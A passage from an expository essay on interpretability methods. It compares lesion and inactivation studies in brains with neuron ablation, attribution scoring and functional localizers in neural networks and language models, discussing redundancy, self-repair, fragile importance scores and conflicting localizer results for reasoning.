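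Even so, Davies argues in *Double Dissociation* that separate components are the best explanation of such a pattern but never the only possible one. How good the explanation is depends on what else could have caused the two deficits.

### Damage at a distance and reorganization

As with Leborgne's lesion, an alternative explanation is that an undamaged area works less well because it has lost input from the damaged one. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow called this *diaschisis*, a term he first used in 1902, according to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis*. *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage* describes it as a drawback of having a brain whose parts interact so much. Von Monakow expected the distant area to recover with time if the lesion was not too severe, so a symptom in the first few days might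 come from an area the lesion didn't damage.

Waiting for the diaschisis to pass creates another problem, because the brain reorganizes after an injury. A patient who speaks normally a year after a stroke may be using different tissue. Reorganization can also begin immediately. In *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, experimenters silenced the primary motor cortex of monkeys with a drug and recorded cells in the premotor cortex during grasping. Cells in both hemispheres changed their activity extensively as soon as the movements became impaired. There may therefore be no time when an injured brain differs from the original only in the missing part.

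### A skill that survives removal but not silencing

Temporary inactivation seems to avoid much of the second problem, because experimenters can test an animal before it has time to relearn. But Otchy, Wolff and colleagues showed in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015) that it can produce misleading results of its own.

Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat learned its own precise sequence of paw movements. Rats that lose the relevant part of their motor cortex still have this skill when they return to the task 5 to 10 days later. But when the researchers injected the same area in five rats with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, performance dropped sharply. The drug acted on a much smaller volume than the permanent lesions had covered. One rat that went through both procedures performed badly under the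 drug but normally ten days after a permanent lesion, without any practice in between.

The researchers got the same result in zebra finches and were able to find out why. A small area called Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which is thought to set the timing of the bird's song. After the researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain, the birds resumed singing two days later and sang much as before. When the researchers instead silenced Nif with a drug, the birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were as variable and unstructured as those of birds without a working HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

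Otchy and colleagues then destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. Spontaneous activity in HVC immediately fell sharply, then recovered over the following hours. By the second day, both the song and the pattern of HVC activity during singing were back to normal. In a simulation, a similar recovery occurred when HVC neurons adjusted their own excitability to compensate for the lost input.

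Silencing Nif had therefore disrupted another area that could work without Nif. Otchy and colleagues call an area *permissive* if a behaviour needs its activity at that moment but gets no essential information from it, as a radio needs mains electricity that doesn't carry the programme. An *instructive* area supplies information or computation that is not available elsewhere. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, said in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) that he was not surprised that temporary and permanent manipulations had different effects, because the brain operates on several time scales.

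In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) got a clearer result by silencing only the motor cortex neurons that send signals to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Rats needed these neurons to learn the lever task but not to perform it afterwards. Silencing the neurons that send signals from the thalamus to the striatum did disrupt the learned skill.

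### A double dissociation without modules

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, raised an objection that does not depend on biology. He damaged an artificial network that read words through their meaning and had no separate components for different kinds of words. The damage still produced a double dissociation between abstract and concrete words, like the one between the patients CAV and PW.

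According to Bullinaria, the network had learned 40 words. It used a layer of ten units to convert letters into a pattern of 98 features of meaning, and another ten "clean-up" units to move an approximate meaning towards the correct one. When Plaut removed connections from the letters, the network mainly lost abstract words, and when he removed connections to the clean-up units, it mainly lost concrete words. Concrete words had more features of meaning and relied more on the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections. Someone who saw only the two deficits might have wrongly inferred that the network had separate stores for abstract and concrete words.

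Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is only about what to call a module, since the two damaged sites contributed differently to the two kinds of words. This is partly right, because the lesions did show that difference, but "abstract words" and "concrete words" would be wrong labels for the two sites.

Malharin and colleagues tested an even simpler network, with one set of connections from letters to meaning and another among the features of meaning. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and randomly removed 10 to 80 percent of one kind of connection. Damage to the letter connections usually affected abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 simulated patients did worse on concrete words. Two patients with opposite deficits could therefore have had the same kind of damage in the same place.

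This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they counted any difference in either direction. Random damage would probably reverse the difference in a few of 100 networks, and most of these reversals would be far smaller than PW's gap between 13 and 67 percent. Small networks also exaggerate the effects of chance, since a single unit can act as a module. Bullinaria found that avoiding this could take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task required.

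Because equivalent lesions varied in their effects, Plaut concluded that single patients are risky evidence. A network researcher can avoid relying on one case. After removing 100 neurons labelled "Colorado", the researcher can remove 1,000 random sets of 100 from the same layers and check how often the model loses Colorado but keeps Wyoming, then do the same for Wyoming. In vision models, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle found separate deficits after lesioning units selective for different categories, such as faces and scenes.

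### Selective units and important units

A neuron with a clear label might seem more important than one that responds to everything. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in image classifiers. They adapted a measure of selectivity from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every class has a selectivity of 0, and a unit that responds to only one class has a selectivity of 1.

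They then switched off one unit at a time and measured how much the network's loss increased. In networks that apply the same detector at every position in an image, they switched that detector off at all positions. In a network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than the others.

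Later studies also found that selectivity predicts importance poorly. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) removed the highly selective units that linear probes identify as most important. This caused only small deficits, and only in some cases. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Dipani and Ratan Murty for the same conclusion.

Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied in 2018 that overall performance is the wrong thing to measure. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) summarize the reply as the claim that a small number of units dominates the accuracy for particular classes. Average accuracy can hide the importance of such a unit. If removing it lowers accuracy on one breed of dog from 80 to 40 percent and leaves the other classes unchanged, the average over ImageNet's 1,000 classes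 falls by only 0.04 percentage points.

This reply doesn't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, because with ten classes the same loss would lower the average by 4 points, which is easy to detect. Less selective units may have mattered more there because they served several classes at once. But the reply is convincing for a label such as "Colorado", since nobody expects a Colorado neuron to matter for text in general. Researchers should test such a neuron on questions about Colorado and on close alternatives.

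Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point to another reason why such studies disagree. One follow-up study confirmed that single selective units mattered little, but when it removed many units cumulatively, selectivity seemed beneficial, possibly because several units did the same job. They also note that ablation can show whether a trained network relies on selective units, but not whether it had to learn them. To test this, they penalized selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from the results that networks do not need class-selective units and sometimes do better without them. A readable neuron may therefore reflect one of several ways a network could have learned a task.

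### Two neurons that each look useless

Consider again neurons A and B, which both fire for Colorado and can each do the job alone. Suppose a later part of the model adds their activations, a and b, and caps the total at 1, so that its output is y = min(1, a + b). Suppose also that a and b are both 1.

| Neurons switched off | a | b | Result y | Loss of signal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
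| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If either of two neurons is enough to pass a signal to the later part of a network, a researcher who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither does anything, although together they carry the whole signal. Testing neurons one at a time can also overstate their effects. If the later part needs both neurons, so that y = max(0, a + b − 1), and the activations a and b are both 1, removing either neuron lowers y from 1 to 0. The two separate effects add up to 2, although there was only 1 to lose.

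One remedy is to remove the neurons in every possible order and average each neuron's effect. In the table, the whole loss always occurs at the second removal, so each neuron has an average effect of 0.5. This average, known in game theory as the Shapley value, correctly shows that both neurons contribute, but it doesn't distinguish this case from the version in which the model needs both neurons, where each also gets 0.5.

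Brains have redundant parts too. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each drive rapid eye movements. *Methods matter* reports that animals have only temporary difficulty after losing either area, but lasting difficulty after losing both. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which each hemisphere could apparently restore the other's activity while mice prepared a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area on one side, its activity pattern quickly recovered afterwards. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the mouse had to move.

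The neuroscientists knew which two areas to test together, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 105 billion pairs of neurons. Labels can narrow the search for redundant pairs, since neurons with similar labels are the obvious candidates.

Training can encourage redundancy. *Dropout*, a common training method, switches off random units so that a network learns not to depend on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can withstand this by copying the same information into several units. Redundant neurons may also be readable. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, built a transformer whose hidden units compute explicit operations such as "A and not B". The model used the features that its readable units tracked, even though the individual units were redundant. So the Colorado neuron's label may still be right even if switching the neuron off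 has no effect.

### Later layers that compensate

In *self-repair*, later components change their output in response to the removal of an earlier one, whereas redundant neurons already carry the same signal before the removal. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called self-repair the Hydra effect and found it even in language models trained without dropout. According to Hu and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that later components partly compensate for the removal of attention heads, by an amount that varies from input to input.

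A language model can partly compensate for a removed component within a single run, without any change to its weights. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the model's score for "Denver" and other early components add 1. A later neuron moderates confident answers by subtracting half of that total, which leaves a final score of 2. Without the head, the early total is 1 and the neuron subtracts 0.5, which leaves 0.5. The head contributed 3 points, but removing it lowers the final score by only 1.5, because the later neuron subtracts less.

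The researcher can measure both the head's direct effect and the total effect of removing it. Removing the head while holding the later neuron at its original value of −2 gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the direct effect is the full 3-point drop in the score. If the later neuron is allowed to change, the score drops by only 1.5. To measure the direct effect in a songbird, an experimenter would have to silence Nif while keeping every cell in HVC firing exactly as before.

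Self-repair and diaschisis both occur because the rest of the system receives unusual input. Self-repair makes the removed part look less important than it was, while diaschisis makes it look more important. Diaschisis can also occur in networks, because a later layer can malfunction on input it never received in training. Unlike a brain, however, a network doesn't recover over the following days.

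### Knowledge neurons and where to edit a fact

Dai and colleagues (2022) used interventions to look for neurons in BERT that store particular facts. They gave the model fill-in-the-blank sentences, raised each neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value, and added up the neuron's effect on the probability of the correct answer. They called the neurons with the largest effects the fact's *knowledge neurons*. Suppressing these neurons made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. In a few case studies, the researchers also used them to update or erase facts without retraining the model.

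This is better evidence than a record of activations, because it shows that the neurons affect the answer. But the fact may also be stored elsewhere, and the neurons may also be used for other facts.

Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where a fact appears to be located in a language model is not a good guide to which layer's weights to edit to change that fact. They located facts using *causal tracing*, which first scrambles the name of a sentence's subject so that the model can no longer complete the sentence correctly. The researcher then restores the original activations at one layer and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. The fact is taken to be located in the layers where the most probability returns.

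Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit can change a model's answer at a layer that didn't supply the original one. Suppose layer 6 adds 4 points to the score for "Paris". An editor could leave layer 6 alone and make layer 12 add 5 points to "Rome" whenever the same subject appears. The model would now answer "Rome", although layer 6 still adds 4 points to "Paris". Similarly, a dentist's anaesthetic can slur a patient's speech even though language isn't located in the jaw. A successful edit shows that a site can control the answer, but not that the model originally got the answer from that site.

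### Importance scores that do not replicate

All these methods assume that researchers can measure a neuron's importance reliably. Mishra tested this assumption in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026). *Pruning* means permanently removing parts of a model to make it smaller, so it requires knowing which parts are expendable. Mishra studied a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and 250,880 MLP neurons as it worked through school mathematics problems. Mishra defined a neuron's importance as the increase in the model's loss on its written reasoning when that neuron was removed, then scored the neurons separately on two halves of the data and compared the rankings.

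| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between the two halves |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

The scores for single neurons were almost useless, and scores became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons. The typical effect of one neuron was 0.000024, and Mishra estimated that rounding errors alone could produce an effect of 0.0001, about four times as large.

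Mishra thinks the main reason is that the effects of individual neurons cancel out. Removing a whole group of 100 neurons made predictions worse for 45 of 50 groups, yet the separate effects of the neurons in each group added up to an improvement for all 50. This shows that scores for single neurons cannot be added together, but it is weaker evidence about the model itself, because the separate effects were too small to measure properly. The same error of −0.00002 in every neuron's score, a fifth of the rounding level, would shift each group's total by −0.002.

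Another possibility is that many neurons matter a great deal, but rarely. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.5 on one token in 20,000 and does nothing elsewhere, its average effect is 0.000025, about the size Mishra found. If that token occurs in only one half of the data, the neuron's measured effect will differ between the two halves. Zhou and colleagues saw the same problem with averaging accuracy over many classes. Rare effects would also explain why Arora and colleagues could score single neurons successfully in Llama, since they measured one narrow choice, between "is" and "are", on pairs of sentences designed to isolate it.

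Mishra's findings on single neurons come from one model family and one kind of task, and a fast approximation to single-neuron ablation failed the study's accuracy check. The result for groups of neurons is better supported. Removing the top-scoring 1 percent of neurons raised the loss by 0.70, while removing random groups raised it by at most 0.085, even when they contained 10 percent of the neurons.

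Mishra also looked for neurons specific to reasoning by subtracting each neuron's importance for other text from its importance for reasoning. Removing the top 1 percent by this measure hurt reasoning less, raising the loss by 0.42. The neurons that reasoning depends on most seem to be largely those that the model needs for everything. Someone who tested them only on mathematics might have mistakenly labelled them "reasoning neurons".

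The scores also depended on what counted as the function. When Mishra scored attention heads by their effect on the final answer instead of on the reasoning, the ranking was nearly useless, because the model had already stated the answer in its reasoning and only had to copy it. Pruning the model with this ranking left it 28 percentage points less accurate than pruning it with the ranking based on reasoning.

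### What to put in a neuron's place

Researchers can ablate a neuron in a network without damaging its neighbours or cutting the connections that pass between them, as a stroke does. They can also undo the ablation and try another on the same input, and the network doesn't heal in the meantime. This removes the objections to lesion studies based on the site of the damage and slow reorganization. Redundancy and compensation by later layers are still problems, and researchers still have to decide what value a neuron should have when it is "off".

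The obvious way to switch a neuron off is to set its activation to zero, and a common alternative is to set it to the neuron's average. Morcos and colleagues found that using the average did more damage than using zero. This could happen if the neuron rarely takes its average value. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on half of all tokens and at 10 on the other half has an average of 5, a value that later layers have never received. The model might then fail because of the unfamiliar value rather than the missing information, as the finches' HVC failed when its usual input suddenly disappeared.

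Comparing replacement values can help distinguish permissive from instructive neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 4.9 and 5.1. Setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers rely on and may make the model break down, while setting it to 5 changes almost nothing. The model needs the neuron's steady output but gets very little information from it, so it would be wrong to name the neuron after an ability the model lost when the neuron was set to zero.

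A third option is to replace the neuron's activation with its activation on another prompt, such as one about Wyoming. The neuron really takes this value on that prompt, and the researcher can predict how the answer should change. The combination of activations may still be unnatural, because this neuron now indicates Wyoming while the others indicate Colorado. Replacing a whole group of related neurons reduces the conflict, but the result applies to the group rather than to a single neuron.

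Researchers can also retrain a damaged network to see how well it recovers. Chen and colleagues removed the 10 percent of connections with the largest weights from image classifiers and retrained what was left. Accuracy stayed 10 to 20 percent below its original level. They traced the permanent damage to a narrow band around the largest 0.1 percent, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing the other large connections. The experiment removed connections rather than whole neurons, and it tested whether a network could learn to do without them, whereas ablation without retraining tests whether the network currently uses them. Once an injured brain starts to recover, its performance reflects both what the lost tissue did and how well the brain has learned to do without it.

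## Functional localizers in brains and in language models

In Mishra's pruning study, importance scores for single neurons were almost useless, while scores for groups of about 100 neurons were reproducible. To ablate a group, a researcher must first decide which neurons belong in it. Neuroscientists choose groups of voxels with a *functional localizer*, a pair of tasks used to find the voxels that respond more to one task than to the other. Several teams have applied this method to language models, and their results mostly agree for language but conflict for reasoning.

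### The face area and the language network

In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun scanned 15 people as they looked at photographs of faces and common objects. In 12 of them, a patch of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe, responded more to faces. The researchers named this patch the *fusiform face area*. They outlined it separately in each person, then tested it in some of them with new pictures. It responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, more to faces than to houses, and more to faces with the hair hidden than to hands. These tests were needed because faces differ from objects in many ways. The comparison with hands makes it unlikely that the area responds to body parts in general.

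Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues introduced a similar localizer for language in 2010. People in the scanner read sentences and lists of made-up words. Both are strings of letters, so the difference between the responses mostly reflects word meaning and grammar. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* describes the usual procedure. Researchers start from broad areas, called masks, where most people in an earlier sample responded more to sentences than to made-up words. Within each mask, they select the 10 percent of the new participant's voxels that distinguish the two most reliably.

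Neuroscientists repeat the selection for each person. Such areas are in approximately the same place in nearly everyone, but *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* notes that their exact location varies considerably. Suppose that in Anna's brain, voxel 100 responds at 2.0 to faces and 0.5 to objects, while voxel 101 responds at 0.8 to both. In Ben's brain, the responses are swapped. Each voxel's average response across the two people is 1.4 to faces and 0.65 to objects. The average shows two moderately selective voxels, although each person has one highly selective voxel and one unselective one. According to *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, this blurring is especially a problem for language areas because areas with other functions lie close to them.

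Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, compare locating a functional brain region to studying the Gulf Stream, which leaves the American coast at a point that can shift by up to 100 kilometres. Oceanographers find the current by its temperature before taking measurements, instead of sailing to a fixed latitude and longitude.

Choosing a few areas in advance also makes small effects easier to detect. A Bonferroni correction for five areas sets the significance threshold at 0.01, while one for 50,000 voxels sets it at 0.000001. In an example from Saxe and colleagues, a body-selective area responded slightly more to body parts seen from another person's viewpoint than from one's own. A whole-brain analysis of twelve people missed this effect, but laboratories in Wales and the United States both found it with localizers. Researchers also avoid double dipping because they choose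 the voxels with one set of scans and measure them with another.

### What a contrast leaves out

Karl Friston, who developed much of the statistical theory behind brain imaging, thought that localizers could hide as much as they revealed. In *A critique of functional localisers*, Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) argued that a localizer is often part of a larger *factorial* experiment left incomplete. In a factorial experiment, researchers test every combination of the conditions they care about. To study how attention affects the response to faces, for example, they would measure responses to attended faces, unattended faces, attended houses and unattended houses.

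Suppose an area responds at 2 to attended faces and at 1 to unattended faces, attended houses and unattended houses. The researchers want to find areas like this, because attention increases the response to faces but not to houses. If their localizer compares unattended faces with unattended houses, the difference is 0, so they never examine the area. Friston and colleagues concluded that localizers can be unnecessary and can sometimes give a biased picture of how the brain is organized.

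Saxe and colleagues replied that using a localizer doesn't commit researchers to the view that the area it finds is a basic unit of the mind. They can use the area simply as a landmark, and later tests can show that it has no single function, as happened with some frontal and parietal areas that respond during a wide range of tasks. An area also doesn't need sharp borders to deserve a name, just as Mount Fuji doesn't. Saxe and colleagues also recommended combining localizers with other methods. In *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, Friston and Henson (2006) expected that only the practice of brain imaging would resolve the debate.

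The two positions are compatible if researchers use localizers to study known areas and designs with a full set of conditions to look for new ones. Friston's objection is harder to dismiss for language models, because adding a thousand prompts usually costs very little, whereas running a full set of conditions in a brain scanner is expensive.

A localizer also has to find the same area when a person is scanned again. Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency and variability in functional localisers*, tested this by scanning 45 people twice with localizers for words and objects. The voxels identified in the two scans overlapped most at the least selective thresholds. A strict threshold may therefore give an area that looks more specialized but is less reproducible.

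Researchers can locate a brain area reliably and still disagree about its function. Some think that the fusiform face area is specific to faces. Others think that it supports expertise in telling similar things apart, and that faces are what most people know best. Experiments with Greebles, invented objects that people can learn to tell apart, were meant to decide between these explanations. But Greebles may activate the area because they look like faces, a possibility raised in *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles a result of appropriate expertise training or caused by Greebles' face likeness?* Comparing responses to faces and ordinary objects cannot settle the dispute, because both explanations predict a stronger response to faces.

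### Electrical stimulation of face areas

If the fusiform face area contributes to seeing faces, disturbing it should change how faces look. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues tested this in a patient with electrodes implanted in the area. When they passed a current through the electrodes, faces looked distorted to him, while other objects changed much less.

A later study, *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, covered more patients and compared real stimulation with a sham version that used no current. The researchers stimulated 52 sites in the fusiform region, 24 of them face-selective. Patients reported distorted faces only during real stimulation of face-selective sites, and only some of those sites produced the effect. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal because they had limited time and equipment at the bedside.

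These results support a causal role for face-selective tissue, but the current may also affect regions away from the electrode. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that, in one patient, stimulating any of four face-selective regions made other face-selective regions less selective, including some in the opposite hemisphere. The distortion may therefore come from disrupting a network of regions. The distortion also doesn't show that every selective site matters, so researchers cannot assume that every unit a localizer finds in a language model matters.

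### Sentences and non-words in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the sentence and non-word localizer on 18 language models. They used 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. Their units were not MLP neurons but the individual numbers in the residual stream after each layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 such numbers each, or 131,072 units. For every unit, they calculated

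t = (m_s − m_n) / √(v_s/240 + v_n/240)

Here m_s and m_n are the unit's average activations for sentences and non-words, and v_s and v_n are the variances. If a unit averages 1.2 for sentences and 0.9 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both, t is 6.6. If another unit averages 10 and 9, with a standard deviation of 5 for both, t is only 2.2. The score therefore measures how reliably a unit distinguishes sentences from non-words.

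The localizer selects the 1 percent of units with the highest scores, which is about 1,310 units in Llama-3-8B. It would select that many for any contrast, even one between two random halves of the same list, so the selected units need a further test.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the language units by ablation in 10 models. Without its language units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool". When the same number of random units was removed instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Removing the 0.125 percent of units chosen by the localizer lowered scores on three sets of language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The language units also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, as the human language network does.

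They then tried two localizers for reasoning. One compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, which in people identifies the *multiple demand network*, a set of areas that are more active during difficult tasks of many kinds. The other, for *theory of mind* (the ability to reason about what other people believe), compared stories about someone with a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. Both kinds of story involve outdated information, but only the first requires thinking about a mind. Ablation gave evidence of units specialized for difficult reasoning in only three of ten models, and for theory of mind in only four.

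### Controls that did as much damage

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed up these mixed results in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with between 3 and 90 billion parameters. They again used layer outputs and the same two kinds of contrast, and set the top 1 percent of units to zero. For comparison, they did the same to the 1 percent with the lowest activation and to random sets of the same size.

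On three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three mathematical ones, removing the top units did not reduce performance significantly more than both controls did. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the lowest units reduced performance significantly more than removing the top ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units chosen for mathematics reduced performance more than removing those chosen for theory of mind.

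Strongly negative values in the residual stream can matter, which could explain the damage from the lowest units. If those units included strongly negative ones, setting them to zero would have been a large change. The stronger effect of the mathematics units on theory of mind is harder to explain, and it is a reason not to label the units "mathematics" or "theory of mind" on the basis of the localizer alone.

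The theory-of-mind localizer had only ten stories of each kind. With so few, 1 percent of units would have a t-value above about 2.55 even if no unit responded differently to the two kinds. Ten stories are enough to find the theory-of-mind network in a person, but brain researchers know roughly where to look and can expect neighbouring voxels to respond alike, neither of which is true for units in a language model.

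Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, therefore wrote much larger localizers, with 1,400 stories in all, and tested them on 20 models. They also used layer outputs and set units to zero, but their control units were those whose activity differed least between the two kinds of story. Ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered performance on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 on their statistical scale. This was 0.06 more than ablating the control units did, so only about a quarter of the drop was specific to the selected units.

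The difference was unlikely to be due to chance, but only three of the eight methods for choosing units clearly produced it. Ablating units chosen by two of these methods also made the models worse at tracking objects in a story. Predicting where a character will look for her keys requires remembering where the keys were, so these units may be involved in tracking objects as much as in theory of mind.

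### Choosing neurons by their estimated effect

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, got much clearer results for reasoning. They studied MLP neurons, and chose them by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by how strongly they responded. Their method, *attribution patching*, is similar to the scoring that Arora and colleagues used for verb agreement. It has five steps:

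1. Write pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =".
2. Run both prompts and record each neuron's activation just before the answer.
3. Calculate the gradient for each neuron, which is how fast the model's preference for the first answer over the second changes as the neuron's activation changes.
4. Multiply the difference in activation by the gradient.
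5. Add up the scores over all pairs for a task, and keep the top 0.1 percent of neurons.

The score for one pair is

score = (z_original − z_alternative) · ∂L/∂z

Here z is the neuron's activation and L is the model's preference for the first answer. The formula estimates how far L would fall if z were replaced with its value from the other prompt. It assumes that L changes linearly with z, so a few calculations can replace a separate run for each of up to 2.5 million neurons.

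The following invented neurons show why this can rank neurons differently from a localizer. The model has to predict whether "are" or "is" comes after "The keys on the table" and after "The key on the table".

| Neuron | Activation for "keys" | Activation for "key" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Responds to the plural and affects the verb | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Responds strongly to the plural but hardly affects the verb | 9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
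| Affects the verb but responds equally to both | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

If neurons were ranked by difference in activation, the neuron that hardly affects the verb would come first. Attribution patching, like removing neurons one at a time, can miss redundant neurons, because a small change to just one of them may have no effect.

Han and colleagues applied the method to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. If each list has 2,000 neurons, two tasks share about 457 neurons within a domain and 117 across domains. Two random lists of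 that size would share about two, so the overlap across domains is also well above chance.

To test the neurons' effects, the researchers ablated the top neurons for one task while the model performed another. They replaced each activation with its value on the alternative version of the second task's prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they came from different domains.

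| Domain of the ablated neurons | Number of tasks | Points lost on other tasks in that domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The figure of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. Many of the formal tasks are also closely related, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. For social reasoning, the loss of 7.9 points is still about four times the loss in other domains, but it leaves most of the ability intact.

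Tasks in the same domain also tend to share vocabulary, which could make their neurons overlap. Han and colleagues answer that GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but cannot do the reasoning tasks, separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if a model is guessing, the neurons that influence its guesses needn't form any pattern, whatever causes the pattern in better models. Their direct check is more convincing, because the overlap still carried information about the domains after they allowed for how similar the prompts were in meaning.

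### English and Chinese neurons

If a localizer finds real specialization, another reasonable way of ranking the neurons should give a similar result. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested this with English and Chinese in 17 models. They ranked MLP neurons by activation times gradient, set the top ones for each language to zero, and measured how much worse each model predicted new sentences in both languages.

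Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. The reverse held for the English neurons in only five, which were therefore the only models to show a full double dissociation. A reader might conclude that Chinese has its own neurons while English is spread through the network.

The results changed when Wu and colleagues used a new ranking in nine of the models, based on how differently each neuron responded to the two languages. Chinese neurons now had a selective effect in seven of the nine, and so did English neurons. Wu and colleagues call this a reversal of the asymmetry, though by this count it largely disappears. Under the original ranking, the sum of the two selective effects was above zero in all 17 models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the effect was +9.8 for Chinese and −0.7 for English, a total of +9.1. That total shows some specialization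 by language, but it comes from the Chinese neurons.

The method of choosing neurons also affected which kinds of number neurons were found. Some neurons in animals respond most to a particular number and less to smaller and larger ones. When Wu and colleagues looked for neurons whose activation correlated with the numbers from 1 to 40, they found only neurons whose activation rose or fell steadily as the numbers increased. A neuron whose activation peaks at 20 has a correlation close to zero, so this search could not rank it highly. A search that allowed for curves found peaked neurons in every model. Of Wu and colleagues' four main results, only the finding that a probe could recover the latitude and longitude of cities held in all 17 models without such complications. That result did not involve choosing neurons or ablation.

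### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

Localizers can also test whether a category that people use matches anything in a model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) examined 67 kinds of grammatical rule in English, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. In seven models, it identified the 1 percent of layer outputs whose activation differed most reliably between the two versions.

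Running the localizer separately on two halves of the sentences for a rule produced two sets of units that overlapped by 63 to 95 percent, depending on the rule. When half of the grammatical sentences were randomly labelled "ungrammatical", the overlap was only about 1 percent. Ablating a rule's units lowered accuracy on that rule by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. Although the localizer was reproducible, the drop varied widely between models, from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma.

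The clearest groups were rules about *agreement*, in which one word has to match another, such as a subject and its verb ("the keys are"), a determiner and its noun ("these keys"), or a pronoun and the person it refers to ("Katherine helped herself"). These kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23 percent of their units with each other, compared with 6 to 8 percent with other rules. Some other linguistic categories, such as quantifiers, barely formed groups. No unit was among the top 1 percent for all 67 rules, which counts against a general "grammar unit".

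Agreement rules in Russian and Chinese also shared units with those in English. In Gemma, the overlap with English agreement was 10 percent for Russian and 2 percent for Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units. This is good evidence that "agreement" is a better label for these units than "English subject-verb agreement".

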